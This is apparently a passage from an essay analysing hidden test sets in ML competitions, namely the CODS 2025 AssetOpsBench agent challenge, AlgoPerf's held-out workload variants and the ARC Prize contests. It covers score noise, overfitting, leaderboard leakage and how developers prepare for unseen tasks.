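The second competition tested *agents*, programs in which a language model does a job in several steps, using other software. It was part of CODS 2025, a data-science conference in India, and used AssetOpsBench, a set of maintenance problems for industrial equipment. A typical job was to list the faults a given sensor could detect in a cooling machine. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* that 149 teams registered, but only 24 named teams scored above zero and 11 received a final ranking.

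Every team used the same language model, Llama-3-70B. In the planning track, teams could change the instructions the model used to break a job into steps. In the execution track, the plan stayed the same and teams changed how the program carried it out.

During the open phase, the organizers scored each attempt on 11 scenarios. Teams never saw the wording of these scenarios, but they learned their overall score and which numbered scenarios they had passed. The organizers then ran each team's best entry in each track on 11 new scenarios. These hidden scenarios counted for 30% of a track's score and the open-phase scenarios for 60%, so teams had more reason to tune for the open-phase score than in 2023.

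The hidden phase was much closer to a known held-out set than to a new kind of task. Patel and colleagues describe the new scenarios as coming from "unseen asset classes", meaning kinds of equipment that the agents hadn't met, but in their own list both the public and the hidden scenarios are largely about a machine called Chiller 6. In one pair, the public scenario is a request for the metadata for Chiller 6, and the hidden one is a request for the metadata for Chiller 3. Another pair differs mainly in whether the question covers the whole of June 2020 or only its first week. According to the appendix, the organizers paired the scenarios to see whether agents could cope with new wordings of the same underlying task.

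| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Mean change | -11.3 | -1.4 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | -0.13 |

An appendix gives the rank correlation for planning as 0.62 instead of 0.69, without explaining the difference. Its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if public and hidden scores were unrelated, is given as 0.04. A correlation of 0.62 would have a p-value of about 0.004 with 20 teams but 0.04 with 11, so the appendix probably covers only the 11 fully ranked teams. Both correlations indicate that teams with good public planning scores tended to get good hidden ones, so the difference hardly matters.

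Overfitting probably explains some of the 11.3-point drop in planning. Each team's public score was its best of up to 50 attempts, which introduces the selection effect described earlier. The hidden set may also have been harder. No entry passed any of four hidden scenarios in 35 runs each, while only three public scenarios were this close to impossible. The practical maximum was therefore 8 of 11 scenarios (72.7%) in the public phase and 7 of 11 (63.6%) in the hidden phase, which are also the best scores that Patel and colleagues list for individual planning entries.

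One of the four impossible scenarios may have been faulty. The scenario was a question about which types of time-series analysis the system supported, and every run scored zero on every quality, including clarity. Patel and colleagues interpret this as the agents declining to act, but a broken test would produce the same zeros. If the test was broken, this scenario could account for up to 9.1 points of the drop. A broken test doesn't explain why execution scores barely fell, because that track used the same scenarios.

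In another appendix, Patel and colleagues argue that the agents did not overfit. They report an average task completion of 43% on the public scenarios and 47% on the hidden ones. But the public average covers about 244 runs per scenario, including early drafts, while the hidden average covers about 35 runs of the teams' best entries. The best entries should outperform drafts, so this comparison can't rule out overfitting.

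### How much 11 scenarios can show

Patel and colleagues found a correlation of -0.13 between public and hidden scores in the execution track, which they call their most striking result. They conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. The team with the best public score fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, and two others rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

These are changes of only two or three scenarios, since each of the 11 is worth 9.1 points. If an agent passes a share p of all scenarios of this kind, its score on k of them has a standard error of

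SE = √(p(1 − p) / k).

With p = 0.5 and k = 11, the standard error of a single score is 15 points, and the standard error of the difference between two scores from separate sets of 11 is 21 points. The public leader's 27-point fall is therefore well within the range of chance, even before allowing for the luck that helped put it in the lead.

This somewhat overstates the noise in the ranking, because every team faced the same scenarios. Adjusting for each scenario's pass rate reduces the standard error to about 11 points.

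Noise of that size limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose every agent is exactly as good on hidden scenarios as on public ones, so that there is no overfitting at all. If the teams' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between the two scores is

10² / (10² + 11²) = 0.45.

If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the expected correlation falls to 0.17. Some evidence suggests that the teams really were similar. They all used the same language model, and one planning entry that was effectively the organizers' starter template tied for the best public score. Other teams wrote instructions up to 12 times as long without getting a higher public score.

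The small number of teams adds a separate uncertainty. Statisticians usually calculate it by converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n teams. For r = -0.13 and n = 13, z is -0.13 with a standard error of 0.32. The 95% range for z is -0.75 to 0.49, which corresponds to correlations of about -0.6 to 0.45. A true correlation of 0.45 would mean that public scores were quite informative, given how noisy they were, so the data don't settle whether they were informative or useless. For planning, the same calculation gives correlations of about 0.36 to 0.87, so the public scores almost certainly carried information.

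Adding tasks reduces the error, but only with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. An organizer would need 44 scenarios to cut it from 15 points to 7.5, and 100 to cut it to 5. For a 5-point difference between two agents' true success rates to equal two standard errors, the organizer would need about 800 scenarios, assuming the agents' errors are independent. More tasks would not make up for having only 13 teams. Even with perfectly measured scores, estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.2 would take nearly 100 teams.

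The final ranking in 2025 was fragile. The winner finished 0.23 points ahead of the runner-up, while passing one more hidden scenario in the execution track was worth 1.6 points. The organizers also scored one minor component on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rest on a scale from 0 to 100. Correcting this mismatch would have reversed the top two places.

Testing how a model does on new tasks requires enough different tasks, however many questions each one has. The 2023 competition used 5,000 questions in its closed stage, enough to measure performance on each task quite well, but they came from just four benchmarks. Birbal's win rate averaged 0.64 across the four, compared with 0.50 for the third-placed entry. Birbal was 0.50 ahead on MATH but 0.27 behind on SAMSum. Because the gap varied so much between tasks, the average lead of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.16, and another four tasks could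 easily have reversed the order. Saroufim and colleagues similarly found that the overall winner came first in only one of eight test scenarios.

### Getting frozen code to run

To test a method on hidden tasks after the deadline, organizers need a frozen copy that works without its developers' help. Entrants in the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge submitted a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building a *container*, which packages a program with the other software it needs. According to the competition's starter kit, *Neurips 1 LLM 1 GPU Challenge*, the organizers would run this file unchanged.

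More than half of the submitted containers failed to build, most often because entrants hadn't specified which versions of outside software their code needed, and newer versions broke it. Some entries relied on files that existed only on the entrant's own computer. The organizers put a lot of work into repairing submissions so that they could test them. This was sensible, since the competition would otherwise have mostly measured how well people package software, but it meant editing entries that were supposed to be frozen. Organizers who repair entries should record every change, because a repair that makes a program run can also affect its score.

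Of the entries that ran, about 10% ran out of memory, and about 30% couldn't answer all the questions in time. Unanswered questions scored zero. The closed stage allowed an average of 7 seconds per question instead of 30, so a slow model could have lost points on the hidden tasks without being any worse at them. The top models all finished in time, so this doesn't affect the comparison among them.

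The 2025 organizers left less room for such failures by supplying a ready-made container and letting entrants edit only marked sections of the code. *AssetOpsBench-Live*, by Shyalika and Yarrabothula, describes how entrants checked their agents on their own machines before submitting them to run on the hidden scenarios. Even so, 53 of 300 attempts (17.7%) failed the platform's checks, mostly because of packaging or formatting errors. This figure can't be compared directly with the one from 2023, because these failures happened during the open phase, when teams could still fix their code and try again. The CODS-2025 AI-Agent Challenge website specified that the same solution would count in both phases, so the entries that went on to the hidden scenarios had already run successfully on the organizers' system.

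## AlgoPerf: a benchmark that tried hidden workloads and recommended dropping them

AlgoPerf is a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks. Its organizers included hidden tests in their first competition and decided afterward that these were probably not worth the resources. They also published detailed running times, which show the effects of the hidden tests more fully than the leaderboard alone.

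### How AlgoPerf scores a training algorithm

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, and the training algorithm sets the size and direction of each change. Researchers have proposed well over a hundred such algorithms, and the main evidence for each one usually comes from its inventors. To compare them more fairly, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, designed a competition that measures how quickly an algorithm trains several different networks to a target level of performance on the same kind of computer.

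AlgoPerf calls each test problem a *workload*, which consists of a dataset, a network, a target and a time budget. The first competition had eight *base workloads*, which entrants knew in full. These workloads included recognizing objects in photographs, transcribing speech, translating German into English and predicting the properties of molecules.

Most training algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In the external-tuning ruleset, entrants supplied one range or list of settings for all workloads. The organizers tried five settings from it on each workload and counted the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median. In the self-tuning ruleset, an algorithm had to find good settings by itself, and any time it spent searching counted against it.

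An entry's score depends on how it compares with the fastest entry on each workload. If it takes r times as long, it gets a credit of

(4 − r) / 3,

or zero if it takes more than four times as long or misses the target. The final score is the average credit over the eight base workloads, so an entry that is fastest on all of them scores 1.

### Variants drawn by lot

Entrants who know all eight workloads can search for the best settings for each one and submit them as a list. Dahl and colleagues originally planned to try 20 settings per workload, more than enough to include a separate choice for each of the eight. Such an entry could win without being useful on a new problem.

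They therefore added 24 *held-out workloads*, three variants of each base workload. Some variants have a different activation function (the formula that each unit in the network applies to its input), and others have more layers or different starting weights. The organizers would draw the test variants at random after entrants had frozen their submissions. For the competition, they drew six, one for each dataset.

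Only the result of the draw was secret. The 24 variants were public, and AlgoPerf's changelog lists code and targets for most of them in a release from January 2024. Entrants could practice on every variant that might be drawn, so this was a much weaker surprise than a task nobody had seen. One advantage of the random draw was that the organizers couldn't know the result in advance either, which mattered because several of them also entered the competition.

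A variant could only lower an entry's score. The entry had to reach the target on the variant within the time budget and within four times the fastest entry's time. Otherwise the organizers treated it as if it had failed the base workload.

### How the baseline lost a score

The molecule workload, OGBG, shows how this worked. Its variant had an extra hidden layer, smaller internal representations, fewer rounds of message passing between atoms and a different kind of normalization. The fastest entry, CASPR Adaptive, reached the variant's target in 0.12 of the time budget, or about 37 minutes, which set the limit for other entries at four times that, or 0.48. The organizers' own baseline entry needed 0.68, about three and a half hours, so it lost its score on the base workload, even though its time of 0.42 there would have been good enough.

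The table shows the eight external-tuning entries that had a valid base score. Times are shares of the time budget, which was the same for both workloads.

| Entry | Base workload | Variant | Variant ÷ base | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.0 | Kept |
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.1 | Kept |
| LAWA Queue | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.0 | Kept |
| Cyclic LR | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.3 | Cancelled |
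| Baseline | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.6 | Cancelled |
| NadamP | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.7 | Cancelled |
| Generalized Adam | 0.31 | 0.64 | 2.1 | Cancelled |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.29 | 0.61 | 2.1 | Cancelled |

The variant did reveal a real difference between the entries. Three trained the altered network about as fast as the original, while the other five took up to twice as long. All five still reached the target within the time budget, and they lost their scores only because CASPR Adaptive was so fast. Without it, the limit would have been 0.76 and all five would have kept their scores, though NadamP would have done so only narrowly.

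The same rule did not penalize a larger slowdown on a workload for reconstructing MRI scans. Schedule-Free AdamW needed 0.13 of the budget for the base version and 0.41 for a variant with a different activation function. That is about three times as long, but still under the limit of 0.60. A more informative rule would have measured how much each entry slowed down between the base workload and the variant, then compared that with the slowdown of a standard algorithm.

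### What the variants changed

The competition drew 18 submissions from ten teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that the variants cancelled seven base scores in the external-tuning ruleset and two in the self-tuning one. Eight of the nine cancellations came from the four-times limit, one came from a crash, and none came from running out of time on a variant.

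When the organizers recalculated the leaderboard without the variants, only two entries changed places. CASPR Adaptive moved from eighth to seventh, ahead of Amos. CASPR Adaptive had lost its translation score because it stopped with an error on the variant before the first evaluation. Kasimbeg and colleagues give running out of memory as an example of such an error. If that was the cause, a user could probably have fixed it by processing fewer examples at a time, so even this swap is poor evidence about how well the algorithm generalizes.

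However, the effect was larger than the rankings reflect, because the five entries that lost their OGBG scores finished second to sixth and so mostly fell together. Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.71, behind Distributed Shampoo with 0.78. On the base version of OGBG, Schedule-Free AdamW took 2.4 times as long as the fastest entry, which would have earned it a credit of 0.53. Averaged over eight workloads, that credit would have added 0.07 and brought its score to about 0.77. The variant therefore accounted for nearly all of Distributed Shampoo's lead.

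The variants might also have cancelled more scores if they had been harder. On a workload for predicting clicks on advertisements, the baseline needed 0.94 of the budget for the base version and only 0.08 for the variant, whose target was easier to reach. On one of the photograph workloads, only one entry had reached the base target, so the variant could cancel only one score. By the published times, the external-tuning entries had 43 otherwise valid scores on the six base workloads with a variant. The variants cancelled seven of these (16%), five of them on OGBG. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that the variants' targets were not very strict. This partly explains why so few scores were cancelled.

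### Costs and the proposed replacement

Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of held-out workloads probably outweigh their benefits. They recommend replacing the six variants with one or two additional base workloads, which they expect to work about as well.

The six variants made up 38% of the total time budget for an entry. This was a lot of compute, since scoring the whole competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics cards each. The organizers think the human effort may matter even more. They had to wait until entrants had frozen their work, as any secret test requires, and they also had the particular problem of designing good variants.

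A variant is useful only if settings tuned to the base workload no longer work best on it. To check this, Dahl and colleagues took 200 combinations of settings for NadamW, a common training algorithm, and ran all of them on both networks. Let h\*(w) be the best combination on the base workload w, and h\*(w′) the best on the variant w′. Let rank(h, w) be the number of combinations that beat h on w. They looked for variants with a high value of

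min{ rank(h\*(w), w′), rank(h\*(w′), w) }.

The value is zero if the same combination is best on both workloads. If it is 15, at least 15 combinations beat the base workload's best combination on the variant, and at least 15 beat the variant's best combination on the base workload. As a rule of thumb, the variant's performance also had to stay within 10% of the original, because a network that can't be trained well isn't a useful test.

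Few modifications met both conditions. Many made a network harder to train but left the best settings unchanged. For two networks, one for photographs and one for speech, Dahl and colleagues found no variant that much changed the ranking of the settings. They instead accepted variants that passed a simpler test of the learning rate alone, and two of the six variants in the competition were of this kind. They describe the search for variants as "far too labor intensive".

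The proposal to use more known workloads makes sense for AlgoPerf because its rules already make specialization difficult. Entrants can't choose different settings for different workloads, except for the number of examples the network processes at once, so each additional workload makes it harder to find settings that happen to suit them all. Before the competition, the organizers also cut the number of settings they tried from 20 to five, too few to include a separate choice for each of eight workloads. They also prohibited code that recognizes a workload and loads settings prepared for it.

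Developers of safety methods usually have more freedom. A company that trains a language model to pass ten known evaluations can add training examples for each one, and could do the same for an eleventh. Extra known tests are a good substitute for hidden ones only if something prevents developers from preparing for each test separately.

### Deterrence

Kasimbeg and colleagues concede that the variants may have had a benefit that doesn't appear in the results. Entrants knew that a brittle algorithm could lose points, and some may have built more robust ones for that reason. The small number of cancellations could therefore mean that the threat worked, or that the algorithms would have been robust without it.

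Such a deterrent effect is plausible. The team behind Birbal, a winner of the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge, limited its use of data related to the open tasks because it expected hidden ones. Preparing was even easier in AlgoPerf, since entrants could run the published variants themselves. But recalculating the leaderboard without the variants can't measure deterrence, because the entrants had prepared for a competition that included them.

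To measure deterrence, an organizer could tell a random half of the teams that hidden variants will count and the other half that they won't, then run the variants on everyone's entries. This would take far more than ten teams. An easier check would be to run the old variants on entries to a later competition that has no hidden variants. If those entries slowed down much more than the entries to the first competition did, that would be some evidence of deterrence, although newer algorithms might also differ in other ways.

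### Why a variant tests less than a new task

Each variant kept its base workload's dataset and type of task, and the organizers deliberately limited the changes to ones a practitioner might try. Eight of the 24 variants involve a new activation function. Dahl and colleagues warn that variants of the same workload may not even require different settings from each other. Chollet's objection to video-game tests with freshly generated levels applies here too, because the developers know what kind of change to expect.

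A variant is also unlikely to expose a weakness that depends on something all the workloads share. For example, every base workload in the first competition was a supervised learning problem, in which the network learns from examples with known answers. An algorithm that fails at reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, could pass all 24 variants. Another limitation, which Kasimbeg and colleagues point out, is that every workload came with a target and a time budget. Entrants therefore knew what performance was achievable and roughly how long to train, which someone with a new problem usually doesn't know.

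For these reasons, the small effect of AlgoPerf's variants is weak evidence about what would happen if an organizer hid entire tasks. Replacing the variants with known workloads loses little because the variants are mild, but replacing entire hidden tasks would lose more.

### Version 1 and its nine known workloads

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports results for version 1 of AlgoPerf. This version has nine base workloads, the original eight plus a language-modeling workload, a kind the 2025 analysis had suggested adding. The paper's list of changes doesn't mention removing the held-out workloads, but its descriptions of the workloads and the scoring rule include none. The organizers therefore appear to have followed their own recommendation to drop them, at least in the self-tuning ruleset, the only one the paper gives results for.

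Results on the new language-modeling workload show how a varied set of known tests can expose a narrow method. An algorithm called AdEMAMix tied for the fastest time on this workload, reaching the target in 27% of the time budget, so it would have ranked joint first on a benchmark made up only of language modeling. But it reached the target on only two of the other eight workloads and came 12th out of 13 overall.

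The 2026 report also measures how well a single configuration (one choice of all the settings) works across the nine workloads. For each of four algorithms, the organizers ran the same 100 configurations on every workload. They gave each run a speed score, the time budget divided by the time to reach the target. For runs that missed the target, they estimated the time from the learning curve, and they gave a zero if it exceeded twice the budget. They then compared the configuration with the best average score against the average for the best configuration on each workload separately:

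retention = max over c of [mean over w of S(c, w)] / mean over w of [max over c of S(c, w)],

where S(c, w) is the speed score of configuration c on workload w.

| Algorithm | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each workload | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

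A single configuration is thus about two fifths to two thirds as fast as separate tuning. Muon is clearly the fastest with separate tuning, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when one configuration has to work for every workload. Letting developers tune for each known test can therefore favor a different method from the one that works best without such tuning.

Retention on an unfamiliar workload could be lower still. The organizers picked the best single configuration after seeing its results on all nine workloads, and they had chosen ranges of settings that contained good values for all nine. Without any further training runs, they could use their existing data to pick the best configuration on eight workloads, score it on the ninth, and repeat this for each workload. This would show how well a configuration performs on a workload that wasn't used to pick it, though the developers would still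 have known about that workload when they designed the algorithm.

Version 1 also happens to include something close to an unannounced task. Kasimbeg and colleagues reran two self-tuning entries from the first competition, which had no language-modeling workload. The old baseline reached the new language-modeling target in 0.43 of the time budget, but the old Schedule-Free AdamW entry missed it. That failure may have had more to do with how the software ran than with what the developers knew. The entry also missed three of the eight original workloads, including two it had passed in the first competition on different hardware and with different time budgets. A version of the same algorithm written in another framework reached the language-modeling target in 0.27 of the budget, level with AdEMAMix.

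## Program synthesis on unseen puzzles: the ARC competitions

The ARC competitions withhold more than AlgoPerf, whose hidden variants were small changes to problems that entrants already knew. An entrant's frozen program has to solve a hundred or more puzzles, each with a rule its developers have never seen. The original puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), which François Chollet released in 2019. Chollet argues that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data.

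### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The program has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

```
   Pair 1             Pair 2             Test
1 0 0   0 0 2      0 0 0   0 0 0      1 1 0   ? ? ?
0 0 0 → 0 0 0      1 0 0 → 0 0 2      0 1 0 → ? ? ?
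0 0 0   0 0 0      1 1 0   0 2 2      0 0 0   ? ? ?
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and change blue cells to red, so the answer is 0 2 2 in the top row, 0 2 0 in the middle and 0 0 0 at the bottom. The first pair also fits a clockwise quarter turn with the same colour change, but the second pair rules that out.

ARC grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a typical puzzle has three example pairs, the program gets two attempts, and every puzzle follows a different logic. Solving them requires only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, not language or factual knowledge.

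### Finding the rule by searching for a program

*Program synthesis* means getting a computer to write a program that meets a specification, which in ARC is the set of example pairs. In the simplest form, a developer writes a list of grid operations, and a search tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into its output.

Suppose the list has four operations: mirror left to right, mirror top to bottom, turn clockwise, and change blue to red. No single operation solves the first pair. Four of the 16 two-step programs do, by combining the colour change, in either order, with the left-right mirror or the turn. Only the two that use the left-right mirror also fit the second pair, and they give the same answer on the test grid.

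Searching for programs is difficult because k operations make kᵈ programs of d steps. With 100 operations, there are 100 million four-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones. Search was still the best method for years. It won the first contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%, when no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. The best single search entry later reached 40%.

Language models can make the search more selective. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. His system ran them on the examples and asked the model to repair the most promising failures. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a later system from the company Poetiq that also has a model write, run and correct code, and combines several independent runs.

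*Test-time training* further trains a language model on each puzzle's examples and altered copies of them, producing a separate version of the model for each puzzle. That version then predicts the output grid directly, without writing an explicit program. Chollet and colleagues report that no direct-prediction system without this step had scored above 11%. Program synthesis and direct prediction tend to solve different puzzles, and the best systems of 2024 combined the two.

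Test-time training changes the weights after the deadline, but the method still counts as frozen for this purpose because the developers fixed the training procedure beforehand and can't adjust it in response to the results. The Zero Resource Speech Challenge used the same arrangement.

### Who can see which puzzles

The organizers divide each generation of the test into three parts.

| | Public | Semi-private | Private |
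|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can download the public part. The organizers test commercial models on the semi-private part, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, so *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of some risk of leakage. The private part is for testing contest entries. In 2024 the entries ran on a machine without internet access, and developers got back only a score.

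The secrecy protects the rule of each puzzle, but the format has been public since 2019, and developers can build a great deal of knowledge of it into their programs. They did this in 2020 with the grid operations, much as Evans coded a solution into ANALOGY in the 1960s. Later teams did it by training on large collections of artificial puzzles, one of which had 400,000. The surprise-language contests were similar, in that entrants knew the task and the data format but not the language.

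### Results from 2020 to 2026

| Year | Test | Best private score | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | icecuber |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 33% | MindsAI |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | MindsAI |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | NVARC |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Fields Model |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Tufa Labs |

MindsAI did not publish its 2024 code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Scores fell in 2025 because the test was harder. The 2026 results came out on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the score the organizers had set for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, had the highest score.

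Pure search also remains viable. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program without any neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger also adapted the program to recover differential equations from noisy measurements, which is some evidence that the approach works beyond coloured grids, although they did the adaptation themselves.

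### The same systems on public and hidden puzzles

Several systems have scores on both public and hidden tasks. The ARChitects' hidden score is from the private set, and the other hidden scores are from the semi-private set. The last row is for ARC-AGI-3, and the other rows are for ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Public | Hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects | 72.5% | 53.5% | -19.0 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | -15.3 |
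| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | -4.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 21% | 18% | -3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | -7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | -4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | -3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.33% | 7.78% | -5.6 |

Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 points between scores on the public and semi-private sets as a sign of overfitting. Akyürek's system was overfitted by that standard, and so was the ARChitects' system if the same limit applies to the private set. Both systems used test-time training. But the organizers also suspect that the sets differ in difficulty, which a fixed limit does not account for.

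The four general-purpose models from o1-preview to Gemini 1.5 can serve as a reference, because they all answered the same simple prompt and nobody had tuned them mainly for these puzzles. On average, their odds of solving a puzzle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 38% lower on the hidden set. The same reduction would take the ARChitects from 72.5% to 62% and Akyürek's system from 62.8% to 51%. Their actual scores were 8.5 and 3.5 points below those figures. With 100 hidden puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the evidence of overfitting is weak for the ARChitects and negligible for Akyürek's system.

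The reference is unreliable because it depends on four low scores, and because the models' training text may have included the public puzzles. If so, the hidden puzzles are easier than this calculation assumes, and overfitting explains more of the gap. Greenblatt's result also suggests the difference in difficulty isn't large, since his system did slightly better on the hidden puzzles.

### What 10,000 scores can leak

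All four contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles for both the running leaderboard and the final result. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on these puzzles, and each score could reveal a little about them.

An entrant could extract this information on purpose. For instance, a program might leave every answer blank if the first hidden puzzle contains a red cell, and the score would show whether the puzzle has one. But this is slow, because each score carries little information. If each puzzle counts as either solved or unsolved, a score on 100 puzzles has 101 possible values and carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. A 10 × 10 grid with ten colours can hold 332 bits, so copying one grid could take 50 scores, and a puzzle has several grids.

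The selection effect described earlier is a more realistic problem. A team might test 100 equally good variants, each able to solve half of all such puzzles, and keep the one that scores highest. That score will be about 12.5 points too high if the variants' errors are independent, and about 6 points too high if the errors have a correlation of 0.75. This is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard but not to explain MindsAI's rise from 33% to 55.5% in a year.

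For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers show entrants their scores on the semi-private set during the contest and use the separate private set for the final ranking. ARC Prize published the final private scores for 2025 and a list of high scores that seems to come from the running leaderboard. The ARChitects scored 16.94% on the high-score list and 16.5% on the private set, MindsAI 15.42% and 12.6%, and Guillermo Barbadillo 11.94% and 6.5%. Selection would produce drops like these, but each is within the range of chance for 120 puzzles, and the teams may have changed their programs between the two lists.

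Besides leakage, the organizers replaced the old puzzles because many could be solved by brute-force search, a method they consider uninteresting. No entry in 2020 solved more than 20% of the private set, but a later analysis found that the entries together had solved 49% of it, all with some kind of brute-force search.

### Preparing for puzzles nobody has seen

Separate sets do not help if developers can produce their own puzzles of the same kind. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests, explains that a developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training data covers the space of likely puzzles so densely that few hidden ones are really unfamiliar.

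The foundation believes that this has happened with leading language models, whether or not the companies intended it. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt didn't mention them or ARC. The model had clearly learned about ARC from its training data. But it might have picked up the codes from the public puzzles and discussions of them, so the test doesn't show how much special training the model had or how far its score depended on that training.

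The 91.25% score on ARC-AGI-2 has a similar limitation. Chen's system achieved it offline on private puzzles, so the score is good evidence that the system can solve new ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence that the same methods would work on a kind of problem their developer had not prepared for.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours and has up to seven possible actions, including clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

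The score rewards learning quickly. If a typical good first-time human player needs h actions for a level and the program needs a, the level score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

as *Schema* (2026) gives it. Taking ten times as many actions as the human therefore earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the program completes.

This withholds considerably more than ARC-AGI-2 does, since the goal is secret as well as the rule. The foundation also made the private games overlap little with the 25 public ones in how they work, so developers who create lookalikes of the public games are practising at least partly for the wrong thing. According to ARC Prize, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, one of the leading contest entrants in mid-2026, found that his results on public games did not reliably predict his leaderboard results.

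The disadvantage is that comparing public and hidden scores no longer reveals much about overfitting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol shown in the table above. Its hidden score was about 40% lower, but the hidden games are harder by design. A random split would have made the gap informative, but it would also have made the hidden games easier to prepare for.

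Zeng and colleagues' own result illustrates why the public games are a poor test. They built a *harness*, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. Their harness applies program synthesis by having the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. With Claude models it scored 98.98% on the public games, after a rerun with a stronger model wherever the first score was below 80. They had no access to the hidden games. The foundation excludes public scores from its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

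### Whether harnesses carry over to hidden games

In a small experiment, the foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers could not yet see. On a variant of one game, TR87, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

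*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as clear evidence that a harness's performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. Its own example is more mixed. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the Duke harness apparently generalized very well to one new game and not at all to the other.

Later results also favour harnesses like the Duke design, which lets a model search its history of the game by writing code. ARC Prize describes the Tufa Labs entry, which led the contest in June, as similar. It used a small open model that wrote and ran Python, and the team found that hand-made tools made it perform worse. Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56% on the hidden games. A developer can evidently write a harness that works on many unfamiliar games, provided it leaves most of the reasoning to the model.

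### Why scores rose so fast in 2026

The foundation tests general-purpose models for its official leaderboard on the semi-private games, using one standard harness that lets a model carry only its own notes from one move to the next. It has since added results with a *provider adapter*, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
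|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | |

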